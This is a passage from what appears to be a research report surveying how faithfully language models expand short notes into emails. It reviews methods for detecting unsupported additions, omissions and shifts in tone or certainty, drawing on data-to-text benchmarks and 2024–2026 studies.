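Before large language models were in common use, researchers automated a version of this comparison with natural language inference (NLI) models. An NLI model takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, Dušek and Kasner (2020) used such a model on text written from structured data, checking whether the data entailed the text and whether the text entailed the data.

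The method first turns each record into a plain sentence with a template. To check from draft to notes, in this report's terms, it takes the generated text as the premise and each input fact as the hypothesis. Any fact that the text doesn't entail is an omission. To check from notes to draft, it takes all the facts together as the premise and the whole text as the hypothesis. If the facts don't entail the text, the text contains an addition. In the paper's example, the facts are that Blue Spice is a pub and that it is by the riverside, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the riverside location but only 0.04 that it entails the pub, so the pub is an omission. The probability that the facts entail the text was only 0.11 because they don't mention children, so the text also contains an addition.

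In the same example, the model mistook an addition for a contradiction. It gave contradiction a probability of 0.72, although nothing in the facts rules out bringing children. This did not affect Dušek and Kasner's results, because they treated any failure of entailment as an error. Someone evaluating expanded notes would need the distinction to count contradictions separately from additions.

Dušek and Kasner's test labels a text as correct or as having an omission, an addition or both. On computer-written restaurant descriptions, its labels matched those of a handcrafted checking script 91.1% of the time. Agreement was 93.3% when the only question was whether the text had any error. On WebNLG, a more varied dataset, the test matched human ratings more than 75% of the time. The test may be more accurate than these figures suggest, because Dušek and Kasner reviewed 100 disagreements from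 each dataset and sided with their test in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG cases.

Accuracy was much lower on restaurant descriptions written by people, at 60.0% for the four-way verdict and 70.0% for the two-way one. Dušek and Kasner attribute this to the greater variety of human wording. The model also rejected reasonable paraphrases, such as "cheap" for a price under £20. Emails are varied and full of paraphrase, so the lower figures are probably closer to the accuracy this version of the test would have had on them.

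When a model expands notes, the larger problem is that the check for additions gives one verdict on the whole text, and nearly every draft would fail it. The check becomes informative when the evaluator tests each claim in the draft against the notes. The check for omissions already worked fact by fact and is still a sound way to compute recall.

### How current pipelines check claims

Current systems use language models both to split a text into claims and to judge each claim. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the claims in a peer review against the paper under review. A model splits the review into self-contained claims, a search step retrieves relevant passages from the paper, and another model labels each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined. Checking a draft against notes in the same way doesn't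 need the search step, because the notes fit in a single prompt.

Models that split a draft into claims omit claims more often than they add unsupported ones. In tests against a reference list of claims, OpenAI's o4-mini had a precision of 0.990 and a recall of 0.817, so nearly all of its claims matched the list, but it missed about 18% of the listed ones. Qwen3-4B, the small open model that the researchers chose for their benchmark, had a precision of 0.889 and a recall of 0.587. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether o4-mini or GPT-5-mini wrote the reference list, so o4-mini's scores may partly measure its agreement with itself.

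Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues accept the low recall because their benchmark tests claim checking, and leaving a claim out of the benchmark does no harm. That reasoning doesn't apply to a draft that someone is about to send. A splitter with o4-mini's recall would leave about two of the eleven units in the Priya draft unchecked, and one of them could be a promise.

Splitting the notes can be harder than splitting the draft, because notes are often lists. *AFCS* (2026) describes a system that extracts individual facts from Wikipedia. In a check of 500 articles, 94.1% of the extracted facts were correct, and the system found 87.6% of the facts in the articles. It found 82.4% of the facts inside lists and tables, compared with 48.7% for a simpler extractor that ignored the layout. A splitter designed for ordinary prose may miss points in bulleted notes in the same way, and an evaluator would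 then count those points as additions even though the sender wrote them.

Splitting a draft into claims can also change its meaning. Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether each extracted claim followed from the answer it came from, and between 91% and 99% did, depending on the tool and the judge. They noticed that VeriScore, which is designed to make each claim readable on its own, sometimes added context that wasn't in the text. An evaluator who doesn't compare the extracted claims with the draft will blame the drafting model for these additions.

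Newer language models beat the older NLI models. When Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues replaced the final step with standard NLI models, macro-F1, the average over the four labels of a score that combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.24. The best language models reached 0.45 to 0.50 on the claims that the paper alone could settle. Part of the gap arose because the NLI models could read only short passages, which doesn't matter when checking an expansion against notes, since notes are short. The rest does matter, because a model trained to choose between entailment, contradiction and neither cannot label a claim as partly supported.

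When checking claims, language models mostly err by being too strict. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues examined 150 errors in which checkers failed to accept claims taken directly from the papers. In 83 cases, the checker had the right passage but rejected the claim because the passage didn't repeat some small detail word for word. Another 54 were search failures, which wouldn't occur when checking a draft against notes. Cochran (2026), in *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, found the same tendency in a model that checked claims against the passages cited for them. Two people agreed on whether 94 of 100 claims were supported, but the model agreed with one on only 69 and the other on only 65. In every disagreement with the model, the people had accepted the claim and the model had called it partly supported or, occasionally, contradicted.

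An automated check of an expanded email will therefore probably report too many additions, especially where the draft words things differently from the notes. A person can correct this with fairly little effort by reviewing only the units that the model rejected, but that won't recover units that the splitter missed.

The text given to the checker matters as much as the checker's strictness. Cochran's script at first cut every cited passage to 1,500 characters, which shortened nearly all the passages cited by one of the two systems compared and none of those cited by the other. The checker judged 18.9% of the first system's claims to be supported, and 40.2% of the second's. With the full passages, the figures were 53.8% and 41.5%. The equivalent mistake with expanded notes would be to leave out an earlier message in the thread that the drafting model had used, which would make facts from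 that message look invented.

Scores for a whole text are more reliable than single verdicts, since some errors cancel out. On 157 model-written biographies, TriQua's precision scores correlated at about 0.9 with scores based on human labels and differed from them by about 0.08 on average. For the Priya draft, an error of that size would be about one unit in eleven. Promises and apologies are likely to be harder to check, because the biographies consist largely of names, dates and jobs, and the checker had access to Wikipedia.

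Splitting can also go too far. Liu and colleagues tested short claims that came with their evidence, which is close to checking one sentence of an email against notes. Checking claims without splitting them had the best overall F1 scores, 86.2 and 87.6 with two different models, compared with 85.9 and 83.5 for TriQua, a splitting method. TriQua was stricter because it rejected a whole claim if any piece failed. This suggests leaving a sentence whole once it makes a single claim, as "I will keep you updated" does.

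Most of these systems were designed to find false statements about the world, and some of their usual steps are poorly suited to checking expanded notes. The six-step pipeline in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) makes each claim self-contained, then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question or repeat other claims. Removing repetition is useful for expanded notes too, but filtering for relevance is risky because the sentence in an expanded email that has no connection to the notes may be the one the sender most needs to see. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) relays a criticism that the relevance filter in SAFE also discards many checkable claims.

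*Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) filters claims in a way that suits expansion better. It filters only the reference answer and keeps every claim in the model's response, so that irrelevant claims count against the response. It then pairs claims from the two texts one to one, with no partial credit. The equivalent for notes would be to keep every claim in the draft but remove from the notes any instructions meant only for the model, such as "keep it short". One-to-one pairing works for recall, but for precision the evaluator has to let several claims in the draft be supported by the same point in the notes.

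Checking that an added claim is relevant doesn't show that the notes support it. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) used models to expand short opinions into longer arguments and rated the results from 0 to 5 on several scales. One scale covers the relevance of the added content, and an expansion scores 5 if everything added relates directly to the original opinion. That standard is reasonable for an argument, whose author may welcome further reasons. But the Wednesday deadline and the incomplete data would also score well on it, because they relate directly to the headcount request and the delay.

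### Measures that give one number for the whole draft

Claim-by-claim checking takes effort, so a single calculation over the whole text is tempting. The most developed is the human contribution ratio of Xie and colleagues, which estimates how much of a text its human input accounts for. It starts from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying them gives *p*(*y*), the probability of the whole draft *y*. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum:

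I(*y*) = −log₂ *p*(*y*) = Σ −log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

I(*y*) is the sum of the tokens' surprise, in bits. A token with a probability of one half contributes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 contributes 10. If the model also has the notes *x*, most tokens become easier to predict, and the sum is smaller, I(*y*|*x*). The notes therefore supply I(*y*) − I(*y*|*x*) bits of information, and φ is that difference divided by I(*y*).

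Suppose a draft takes 300 bits to encode without the notes and 180 bits with them. Then φ = (300 − 180)/300 = 0.40, so the notes account for 40% of the draft's information, and the other 60% comes from choices they didn't determine.

The measure held up well in tests of its intended use. The human annotators agreed with its ranking on about 96% of 1,500 pairs, but the φ values in each pair differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came where the gap was below 0.2. Asking for news articles in formal, informal, storytelling or neutral styles changed φ very little. Commercial chatbots often don't release their probabilities, so Xie and colleagues also scored the chatbots' output with an open model, and φ still fell as the input became less detailed. Another version estimates the minimum human contribution from the finished text alone, and its rankings matched the annotators' judgments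 on 92.87% of the same pairs. In examples from real ChatGPT conversations, the measured human contribution was 92.86% for an editing request and 16.14% for a creative one.

This shows that φ can distinguish a detailed input from a sparse one. But a stock promise hardly changes φ, because predictable words carry few bits. Suppose the 300-bit draft is the email to Priya, and its closing promise to prevent a repeat carries 12 bits without the notes and 10 with them. Because the promise comes last, deleting it doesn't change the probabilities of the earlier words. The totals fall to 288 bits without the notes and 170 with them, so φ rises only from 0.40 to 118/288, or 0.41.

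The ratio can count the model's additions as the sender's. "I am sorry to say" appears in the draft before any mention of the delay, so an apology there would be unlikely without the notes. A note about a late report makes one likely. If the notes reduce the surprise of those words from 8 bits to 3, φ counts the 5-bit difference as the sender's contribution, although the sender never apologised.

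In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) describe a related weakness in a system that writes running summaries of long conversations and documents. One of its training signals is a similar log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much a summary helps a model predict the information a later task will need. They argue that a model trained on this signal alone can succeed by inventing plausible text that fits the task but has no basis in the source. To discourage this, they add a second signal that ties each summary to its source.

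The length ratio, the draft's word count divided by the note's, is a much simpler measure. The email to Priya has 71 words and its note has 12, a ratio of 5.9, which suggests many additions. In the mobile email study by Zindulka and colleagues, replies averaged 302.5 characters when people wrote without AI and 536.1 when they could generate whole messages, an increase of 77%. Some of the extra length was probably harmless convention, since 14.3% of the unaided emails had no closing line, compared with a single email in the whole-message condition. The ratio can't distinguish a polite closing from a new commitment such as "by Wednesday", which adds only two words.

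In a round-trip test, a model compresses the draft back into notes, and the evaluator compares the result with the original notes. Wang, Collins and colleagues (2023) used a similar idea for training in *Faithful Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation through Cycle Training*. They paired a model that turned structured records into text with one that turned text back into records, and trained each to recover the other's input. With only 100 matched examples to start from, this method worked nearly as well as training on full datasets. It suits that task because a record and its description are supposed to contain the same information.

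Compressing a draft back into notes and comparing them with the originals can reveal that the draft lost one of the sender's points, but it can miss everything the model added. A good compression of the email to Priya would read something like "Q3 report late, vendor data, Friday, need headcount numbers". This matches the original notes because compressing the email removed all seven additions. Telling the model to keep every detail would bring "Wednesday" back, but the output would then be a list of claim units, which the evaluator would still have to compare with the notes one at a time.

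## How often models add facts to structured data

Data-to-text generation means writing prose from structured data, such as a table, a product record or a list of facts. It is the clearest test of how much models add, because the evaluator has the whole source and doesn't need to ask anyone what it meant.

### How training texts teach a model to add

The problem became obvious when researchers began using neural networks for this task. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (2017), Wiseman, Shieber and Rush trained networks to write basketball reports from tables of game statistics, using sportswriters' reports as examples. The networks' reports were fluent but often wrong, partly because sportswriters also mention things like injuries and upcoming games, which a table of points and rebounds doesn't contain.

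A training text that contains facts missing from its data is a *divergent reference*. Training makes the example texts as probable as possible, which means minimising −log *p*(*y*|*x*) for data *x* and example text *y*. Suppose 100 restaurant records have no price, but 30 of the descriptions people wrote for them mention one anyway. If the model mentions a price with probability *m*, its average loss on that choice is

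−0.3 log *m* − 0.7 log(1 − *m*),

which is smallest when *m* = 0.3. Never mentioning a price would make the loss infinite. The model therefore learns to give a price for about 30% of the restaurants whose records have none. It can't learn which price is right, because nothing in the record predicts it, so it falls back on common ones.

*How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026) describes a case from a 2018 competition. The record contained a name (Cotto), a type (coffee shop) and a nearby landmark. One neural system wrote that Cotto was "a coffee shop with a low price range", though the record gave no price. That description scored 85, the same as one that left out the coffee shop. A description that kept to the record scored 100.

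The descriptions in ToTTo, the table dataset that Rashkin and colleagues used, are Wikipedia sentences from which annotators deleted whatever the table didn't support. Even so, some of these human-written descriptions failed Rashkin and colleagues' attribution test.

Today's language models learn mostly from ordinary text that never had a matching record, so the mechanism applies to them less directly. Dušek argues that their later training doesn't check correctness either, because instruction tuning is still imitation, with better examples, and training on human feedback rewards plausible answers, even if they are wrong. The finished emails in a model's training data also contain far more than any notes their authors might have written first, so nearly all of them would be divergent references for those notes.

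### The 2024 benchmark

Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, tested general-purpose language models on the task without training them for it. They collected new records from public sources, to avoid benchmarks the models had already seen, and asked for five kinds of text: weather forecasts, phone descriptions, ice hockey reports, captions for health statistics, and short descriptions of entities in Wikidata, an online database of facts. The prompt told the models to use only facts from the data.

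The three open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each had 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of their texts, depending on the model, and GPT-4 found one in 89% to 94%. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did better, at 61% according to the crowdworkers and 76% according to GPT-4. These models are all obsolete, so the error rates are now mainly of historical interest.

The kinds of error are more useful. Weather forecasts, written from the most complex data, averaged more than eight errors each. In the Wikidata descriptions, written from the simplest data, crowdworkers counted 1.01 unsupported additions per text but only 0.11 contradictions. A model has little to misread in a short list of facts, but it also has little material for a paragraph. Notes are closer to the Wikidata facts than to five days of weather readings.

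While setting up the test, Kasner and Dušek also found that the models guessed units when a record didn't specify them, which mattered for wind speeds that could have been in metres per second or kilometres per hour. When the researchers supplied a sample text to imitate, without the data behind it, the models copied names from the sample into their output. Someone who gives a drafting tool an old email as a style guide may have the same problem.

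### The same test with newer models

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, repeated the experiment on the same benchmark with larger and more recent models. GPT-5.1 compared each text with its record, marked the errors and sorted them into the four types that Kasner and Dušek had used. The instructions to GPT-5.1 included an example about an actor, Aditi Bhagwat. The data contained only her occupation, television actor, and her date of birth, in 1981:

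| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Contradicts the data | She was born in 1991 |
| Not checkable | The data neither support nor contradict it | She is "popular" and "Indian" |
| Misleading | Gives a wrong impression without being strictly false | She "used to be" an actor |
| Other | Irrelevant, repetitive or badly written | A remark about where the data came from |

In the draft to Priya, the incomplete vendor data and the Wednesday deadline would both count as "not checkable". The phrase "I am sorry to say" might count as "misleading" if Priya took it as an admission of fault.

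The next table shows the average number of errors per text, with "not checkable" errors in brackets. Qwen3-32B is an open model with 32 billion parameters. The last column shows results for the same model after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task.

| Text | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata description | 0.12 (0.12) | 0.45 (0.39) | 0.09 (0.03) |
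| Ice hockey report | 0.37 (0.36) | 0.63 (0.54) | 0.02 (0.01) |
| Weather forecast | 0.76 (0.32) | 2.53 (0.35) | 1.86 (0.11) |
| Phone description | 1.05 (1.04) | 0.49 (0.42) | 0.65 (0.23) |
| Health caption | 0.53 (0.16) | 0.99 (0.05) | 0.43 (0.03) |
| Average | 0.57 (0.40) | 1.02 (0.35) | 0.61 (0.08) |

About 70% of GPT-4.1's errors were additions. Its phone descriptions almost never contradicted the phone's record, but 57% contained something the record didn't support. Song and colleagues suggest that training gives models a lot of information about phones, so some of those additions may have been true.

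Contradictions have become much rarer since the 2024 results, but additions have not. GPT-4 counted 1.76 contradictions and 0.38 additions per text from GPT-3.5, while GPT-5.1 counted 0.11 contradictions and 0.40 additions per text from GPT-4.1. GPT-5.1 may detect more additions than GPT-4 did, so the addition rate could have fallen somewhat, but probably not nearly as far as the contradiction rate. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which may add less.

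The count of additions also depends heavily on the judge. Song and colleagues used both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to score the Qwen models. Gemini found 0.12 additions per text from the original Qwen3-32B, about a third of GPT-5.1's count. For phone descriptions, Gemini found 0.03 and GPT-5.1 found 0.42.

### What fine-tuning changed

Song and colleagues fine-tuned their models on WebNLG, a collection of about 40,000 small sets of facts, each with a human-written text that matches it. None of the training examples came from the five kinds of text in the benchmark. For Qwen3-32B, additions fell by about three quarters, from 0.35 to 0.08 per text, while contradictions fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. Gemini's counts of additions fell by a similar proportion. The account of divergent references predicts this drop, since a model trained on texts that match their data should mostly stop adding facts.

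Some of the improvement may come from writing less. The fine-tuned model's hockey reports were 40 tokens long, compared with 75 for the original model's. For phones, GPT-5.1's rating of how well the text covered the important content dropped from 3.84 to 3.23 out of 5, and total errors rose. But shorter output can't explain all of the improvement, because the weather forecasts and health captions got longer and still contained fewer additions.

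More evidence about the cause comes from Song and colleagues, who fine-tuned Qwen3-32B separately on WebNLG and KELM-Q1. KELM-Q1's texts were matched to facts automatically, and less reliably than WebNLG's. The model trained on KELM-Q1 averaged 2.00 errors per text, compared with 0.61 for the one trained on WebNLG, and covered less of the content. But KELM-Q1 is less than half the size of WebNLG, and the averages include every type of error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of divergent references.

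Results from small models show that adding facts and misreading them are separate problems. Fine-tuning the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 on WebNLG doubled its errors, from 2.31 to 4.66 per text. Song and colleagues then trained the small model on texts that the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model had written for records like those in the benchmark. The best general version of the small model made only 0.05 additions per text, far fewer than GPT-4.1, but it made 0.90 contradictions, about eight times as many as GPT-4.1. Since GPT-4.1 reads records much more accurately, its additions probably come more from habit than from lack of ability.

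### Whether people agree on what counts as an addition

Three of the researchers on the project also marked errors by hand in 240 texts, from 60 records and four systems. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, varied with the type of error and with what they were judging:

| Type | Which words are wrong | Number of errors in a text | Average errors per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
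| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Song and colleagues emphasise the last column and conclude that "not checkable" is a much more subjective category than "incorrect". That holds for comparing systems, but not for judging a single text, where the annotators' agreement was about equal for both types and not high for either. Two careful people who list the additions in the same email will probably produce overlapping but different lists, and the same goes for contradictions.

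Averaging over many texts normally improves agreement, because each annotator's oversights cancel out. That seems to have happened for contradictions but not for additions. Perhaps each annotator applied their own consistent threshold, with one always accepting a word like "popular" and another always rejecting it, and averaging can't remove that kind of difference. Or the four systems may have made similar numbers of additions. Alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the spread of the scores, so it tends to be low when the scores are close together. The published figures fit either explanation.

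If thresholds are the cause, a written rule about what to accept should help. The rule matters most for comparing how much two drafting tools add, because a small difference could otherwise depend on who did the marking.

For "misleading", agreement was no better than chance at any level. Such errors are rare, which makes alpha unstable, but the model judges also disagreed. GPT-5.1 marked 35 misleading passages in the 240 texts and Gemini marked 95. This is a serious problem for measuring elaboration drift, because a draft can give a wrong impression of the sender without containing a false statement. Asking annotators whether a passage is misleading evidently doesn't work, but a narrower question might, such as whether Priya would conclude that the sender was at fault.

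These annotators were also specialists who could see the complete record. People judging a draft against someone else's notes would have less information and would probably agree less.

### Other tasks and newer models

How often models add facts rather than contradict the data depends on the task. In *FreshTab*, Onderková, Plátek and colleagues (2025) asked six open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, for one-sentence insights about Wikipedia tables, many of which required counting, ranking or comparing. Across 3,000 insights from four of the models, crowdworkers marked 795 contradictions and 195 uncheckable claims, although they sometimes used "incorrect" and "misleading" interchangeably. Expanding notes rarely involves arithmetic, so it is closer to writing the descriptive texts in the other benchmark.

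Dušek, who worked on both benchmarks, reports that newer models make fewer but subtler errors. Much of this evidence comes from one research group in Prague, and Song and colleagues used that group's records and error types, so the studies are not fully independent.

Additions look negligible when measured as a share of words. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined several existing datasets in which people had marked unsupported or contradictory passages. Such passages made up only about 4% of the words in 900 data-to-text responses, which averaged 182 words each. Likewise, the added phrase "by Wednesday" makes up less than 3% of the email to Priya.

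Those 900 responses come from *RAGTruth* (2024), whose annotators noticed that some models often treated an empty field in a record as a "no". For example, a model might turn an empty field for outdoor seating into a statement that a restaurant has none. The annotators counted this as baseless information, because an empty field means only that the answer is missing.

### From records to notes

Notes are full of such gaps. If a sender doesn't mention whether the delay affects other work, a model could tell Priya that everything else is on schedule. The guessed units and misread empty fields suggest that models fill gaps even when the source is a structured record, and there is little reason to expect them to add less when they expand 12 words of notes.

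The low rate of contradictions on simple records probably carries over to notes too, but notes can be more ambiguous. A phone's record has named fields with definite values, whereas "Friday now" has at least three readings. A draft can follow one of them and still contradict what the sender meant, and someone comparing the draft with the notes won't see the error.

These percentages measure how often models add material when they shouldn't, but not how much of an expanded email its sender would reject. Kasner and Dušek told their models to add nothing, so every addition was an error, whereas someone who asks for an email wants some additions.

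The success of fine-tuning is also harder to repeat with note expansion. A phone description can match its data exactly and still be good, but the notes to Priya, expanded the same way, would become four flat sentences about a late report, vendor data, Friday and headcount numbers. Training examples for expansion therefore have to add to the notes, and someone has to decide which additions the model should learn to make.

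## Measuring changes in tone, certainty and stance

A draft can keep every fact in the notes and still sound like someone else. Suppose the model had ended the email to Priya with "Whenever you have a moment, could you possibly share your headcount numbers?" A claim-by-claim check would find nothing wrong with that sentence, but the sender wrote "need" in the notes, and Priya might think the numbers can wait.

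The obvious way to measure such a change is to compare the tone of the draft with the tone of the notes. This fails because notes have almost no tone. "Q3 report late" is curt because it is a note, and its author may write long, friendly emails. Let *f* be any measure of tone, such as warm words per 100 words. Let *n* be the notes, *d* the draft, and *a* the email the author would have written without help. Then

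*f*(*d*) − *f*(*n*) = [*f*(*a*) − *f*(*n*)] + [*f*(*d*) − *f*(*a*)].

The first bracket is the warmth the author would have added anyway, so only the second is tone shift. For example, the notes might contain no warm words, while the author's own email would have 3 per 100 words and the model's draft has 5. Comparing the draft with the notes would then give a shift of 5, although the model is responsible for only 2.

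Authors rarely write *a*, so the best substitute is a set of emails they wrote earlier, without a model, to similar readers about similar matters. *PersonaMail* (2026), which describes a tool for setting the tone of emails, reviews research showing that relationship and situation both influence tone. Routine updates are therefore a poor baseline for an apology. A set of emails also shows how much the author's tone normally varies, so an evaluator can ignore differences within that range.

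How much a model changes a text's style depends strongly on the style of the original. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. On 13 measures of style, all three models moved the stories in the same direction, towards longer words, more varied vocabulary and fewer uses of "I". Contractions such as "can't" fell by 1.15 standard deviations in transcripts of speech, but by only 0.11 in written recollections. The models seem to move every text towards the same polished register, and notes start even further from it than speech does.

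### Word lists

The simplest tool is a lexicon, a list of words with labels. The NRC Emotion Lexicon, which several of these studies use, links English words to eight emotions, such as trust and fear, and to positive or negative sentiment. A program counts the matches in a text. Since drafts are usually longer than the text they replace, the evaluator has to divide each count by the number of words before comparing them.

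Counts of hedging words can mislead when the texts being compared differ in length. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts of medical records with the versions clinicians signed, across 62,811 pairs of sections. They searched for 536 hedging terms, such as "likely" and "maybe". The passages that clinicians replaced contained 6,990 hedges, and the replacements contained 10,381. But the replacements were also longer, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8. The rate was about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing and 3.0 after, so most of the increase came from the added length.

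Percentage changes can be misleading when the baseline is close to zero. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) applied 57 automatic measures to arguments that language models had rewritten. One measure scored sentiment from −1 to 1, and they reported each change as a percentage of the original score. For their strongest model, the mean change was +629% and the median was −15%. A rise from 0.01 to 0.11 counts as 1,000%, while an equal rise from 0.50 to 0.60 counts as 20%. Notes will often score near zero, so evaluators should report changes in points on the scale.

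Lexicons also ignore context. A list that labels "sorry" as sad will find sadness in a routine apology for a late report.

### Embedding distance

An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two vectors *u* and *v*, the usual comparison is cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

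which is 1 when they point in the same direction. It can register a change of meaning even when no word on any list has changed. Its weakness is that it combines topic, content and style in one number, and nothing in the mathematics says how low is too low.

Two research groups used the same embedding model, MiniLM-L6-v2, and reached opposite conclusions. The average similarity between van Nuenen's stories and their rewrites was 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the rewriting model, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts, and van Nuenen took this as confirmation that rewriting changed form and not content. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) concluded in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that models alter meaning. Their essays all dealt with one topic, and they plotted only the two directions in which the vectors varied most, so fairly small differences could spread across the whole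 plot. The distances alone aren't enough to establish either conclusion. Changing "I hope to send it on Friday" to "I will send it on Friday" would probably barely move the vector, though the sender might care about that change more than anything else in the email.

### Hedges and certainty markers

A hedge lexicon is meant to detect that kind of change. Three reviewers labelled each term in Zhou and colleagues' list as making a statement more certain, less certain or neither, and they agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.72). The most common substitution was "likely" to "possibly", which clinicians made 71 times. This lowers the stated confidence, but "likely" is already labelled "less certain". It seems almost certain that "possibly" is too, in which case the swap leaves the score unchanged. The next most common substitution, "or" to "if", has little to do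 with anyone's confidence. A scale that ranked "will" above "should", and "should" above "might", would catch more of the changes that matter in an email.

Hedges can also soften a request without weakening any claim. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reports that models rely heavily on ways of being polite that minimise imposition, such as hedging and indirectness, even where people prefer to build rapport. A hedge count would include "could you possibly share your numbers" as uncertainty, although the sender is certain of needing them, so evaluators should score claims and requests separately.

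Claims can become stronger with no change in their hedges. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways of broadening a finding: dropping the quantity or group it applied to, moving it from the past tense to the present, and turning it into a recommendation. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarise these abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion ranged from 19 for Claude 2 to 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, with 65 for ChatGPT-4o. Many of the broader claims still contained words like "suggests" and "may", so scoring them with a hedge lexicon would have classed them as cautious.

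Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies mostly made this worse. ChatGPT-4o's figure rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. The models date from early 2025 or earlier.

These results concern summaries, where a model can drop qualifications that were in the source, but notes usually contain none. A reader can't tell from the note "vendor data" whether the problem happened once or happens every quarter, so a model that writes "our vendor's data often arrive late" hasn't dropped a qualification or contradicted the note. The three categories are still useful for checking such a sentence, but the rates for summaries don't apply to expanded notes.

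### Ratings by authors and readers

All of these instruments measure the text, but tone depends on how a reader takes it. The most direct way to measure tone is to have recipients rate the draft and the author's own version without knowing which is which. Röttger and colleagues collected ratings this way, and their results are the best evidence that the model determines more of the tone when it is given bullet points than when it is given a full paragraph.

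The author should also rate how they meant to sound, before seeing the draft. That rating can't replace the author's own version, because people misjudge how their emails come across. If the author wanted to sound firm and Priya finds the draft apologetic, the model may have caused the mismatch, or the author's own email might have sounded apologetic too.

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, show how much a text-based measure can miss. They took messages that people had already rated for qualities such as hostility, had four small open models polish them, and tested how well a reader could still recover the ratings. For message *m* with rating *s*, polisher Π and reader ρ,

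retention = corr(ρ(Π(*m*)), *s*) / corr(ρ(*m*), *s*).

A retention of 100% means that differences between senders are as detectable in the polished messages as in the originals. After polishing by Llama 3.1 8B, retention was 42% for hostility and 67% for politeness, but 100% for positive or negative sentiment. A check of sentiment alone would have missed these losses. In one pair of comments, the reader's hostility scores fell from 0.33 to 0.04 and from 0.93 to 0.01, so the comment that was originally more hostile scored as less hostile after polishing. Retraining the reader on polished text recovered only 39% of the lost hostility signal, which suggests that polishing removed most of that signal rather than changing its form.

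The "readers" here were mainly trained classifiers, and the hostile messages were online comments, not work emails. The loss also depended on how much the model rewrote. Qwen3-14B changed only about 10% of the words and kept at least 94% of every social signal. Notes may have no signal to keep. "Friday now" could come from someone who is annoyed or someone in a hurry, and the model will probably make both sound pleasant.

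### The 2026 study of distorted writing

The study by Abdulhai and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on how models change what people argue, and it includes a test of expansion. The researchers first asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 access to GPT-4o mini, to use however they liked, and the other 45 wrote without a model.

Of the 55, 28 said the model had produced less than 40% of their text, and the transcripts supported this. The researchers compared the other 27, the heavy users, with the people who had no model. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among heavy users. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would rise to about 51%. Their essays also contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own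 voice, but they were about as satisfied as everyone else.

The rise in neutral essays is weaker evidence than it looks. Access to a model was randomly assigned, but people chose how heavily to use it, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Comparing the full randomized groups of 55 and 45 would have avoided this problem. The questionnaire before the task asked about writing and AI but not about money and happiness, so the trial didn't record participants' initial views on the topic. GPT-4o, not a person, classified which essays were neutral. The trial shows that heavily assisted essays were more often neutral, but not that their writers had wanted to take a side.

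The second test has a better baseline because it compares the models' output with the writers' own revisions. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students wrote essays on self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the original essays to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay from its first paragraph, and expand on its ideas "with more detail and depth".

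The table shows how word densities changed from the original essays under the general instruction.

| | Students' revisions | Models' revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% either way | Up 57% to 90% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% either way | Down 40% to 60% |
| Positive words | Typically under 5% either way | Up 37% to 54% |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% either way | Up 24% to 38% |

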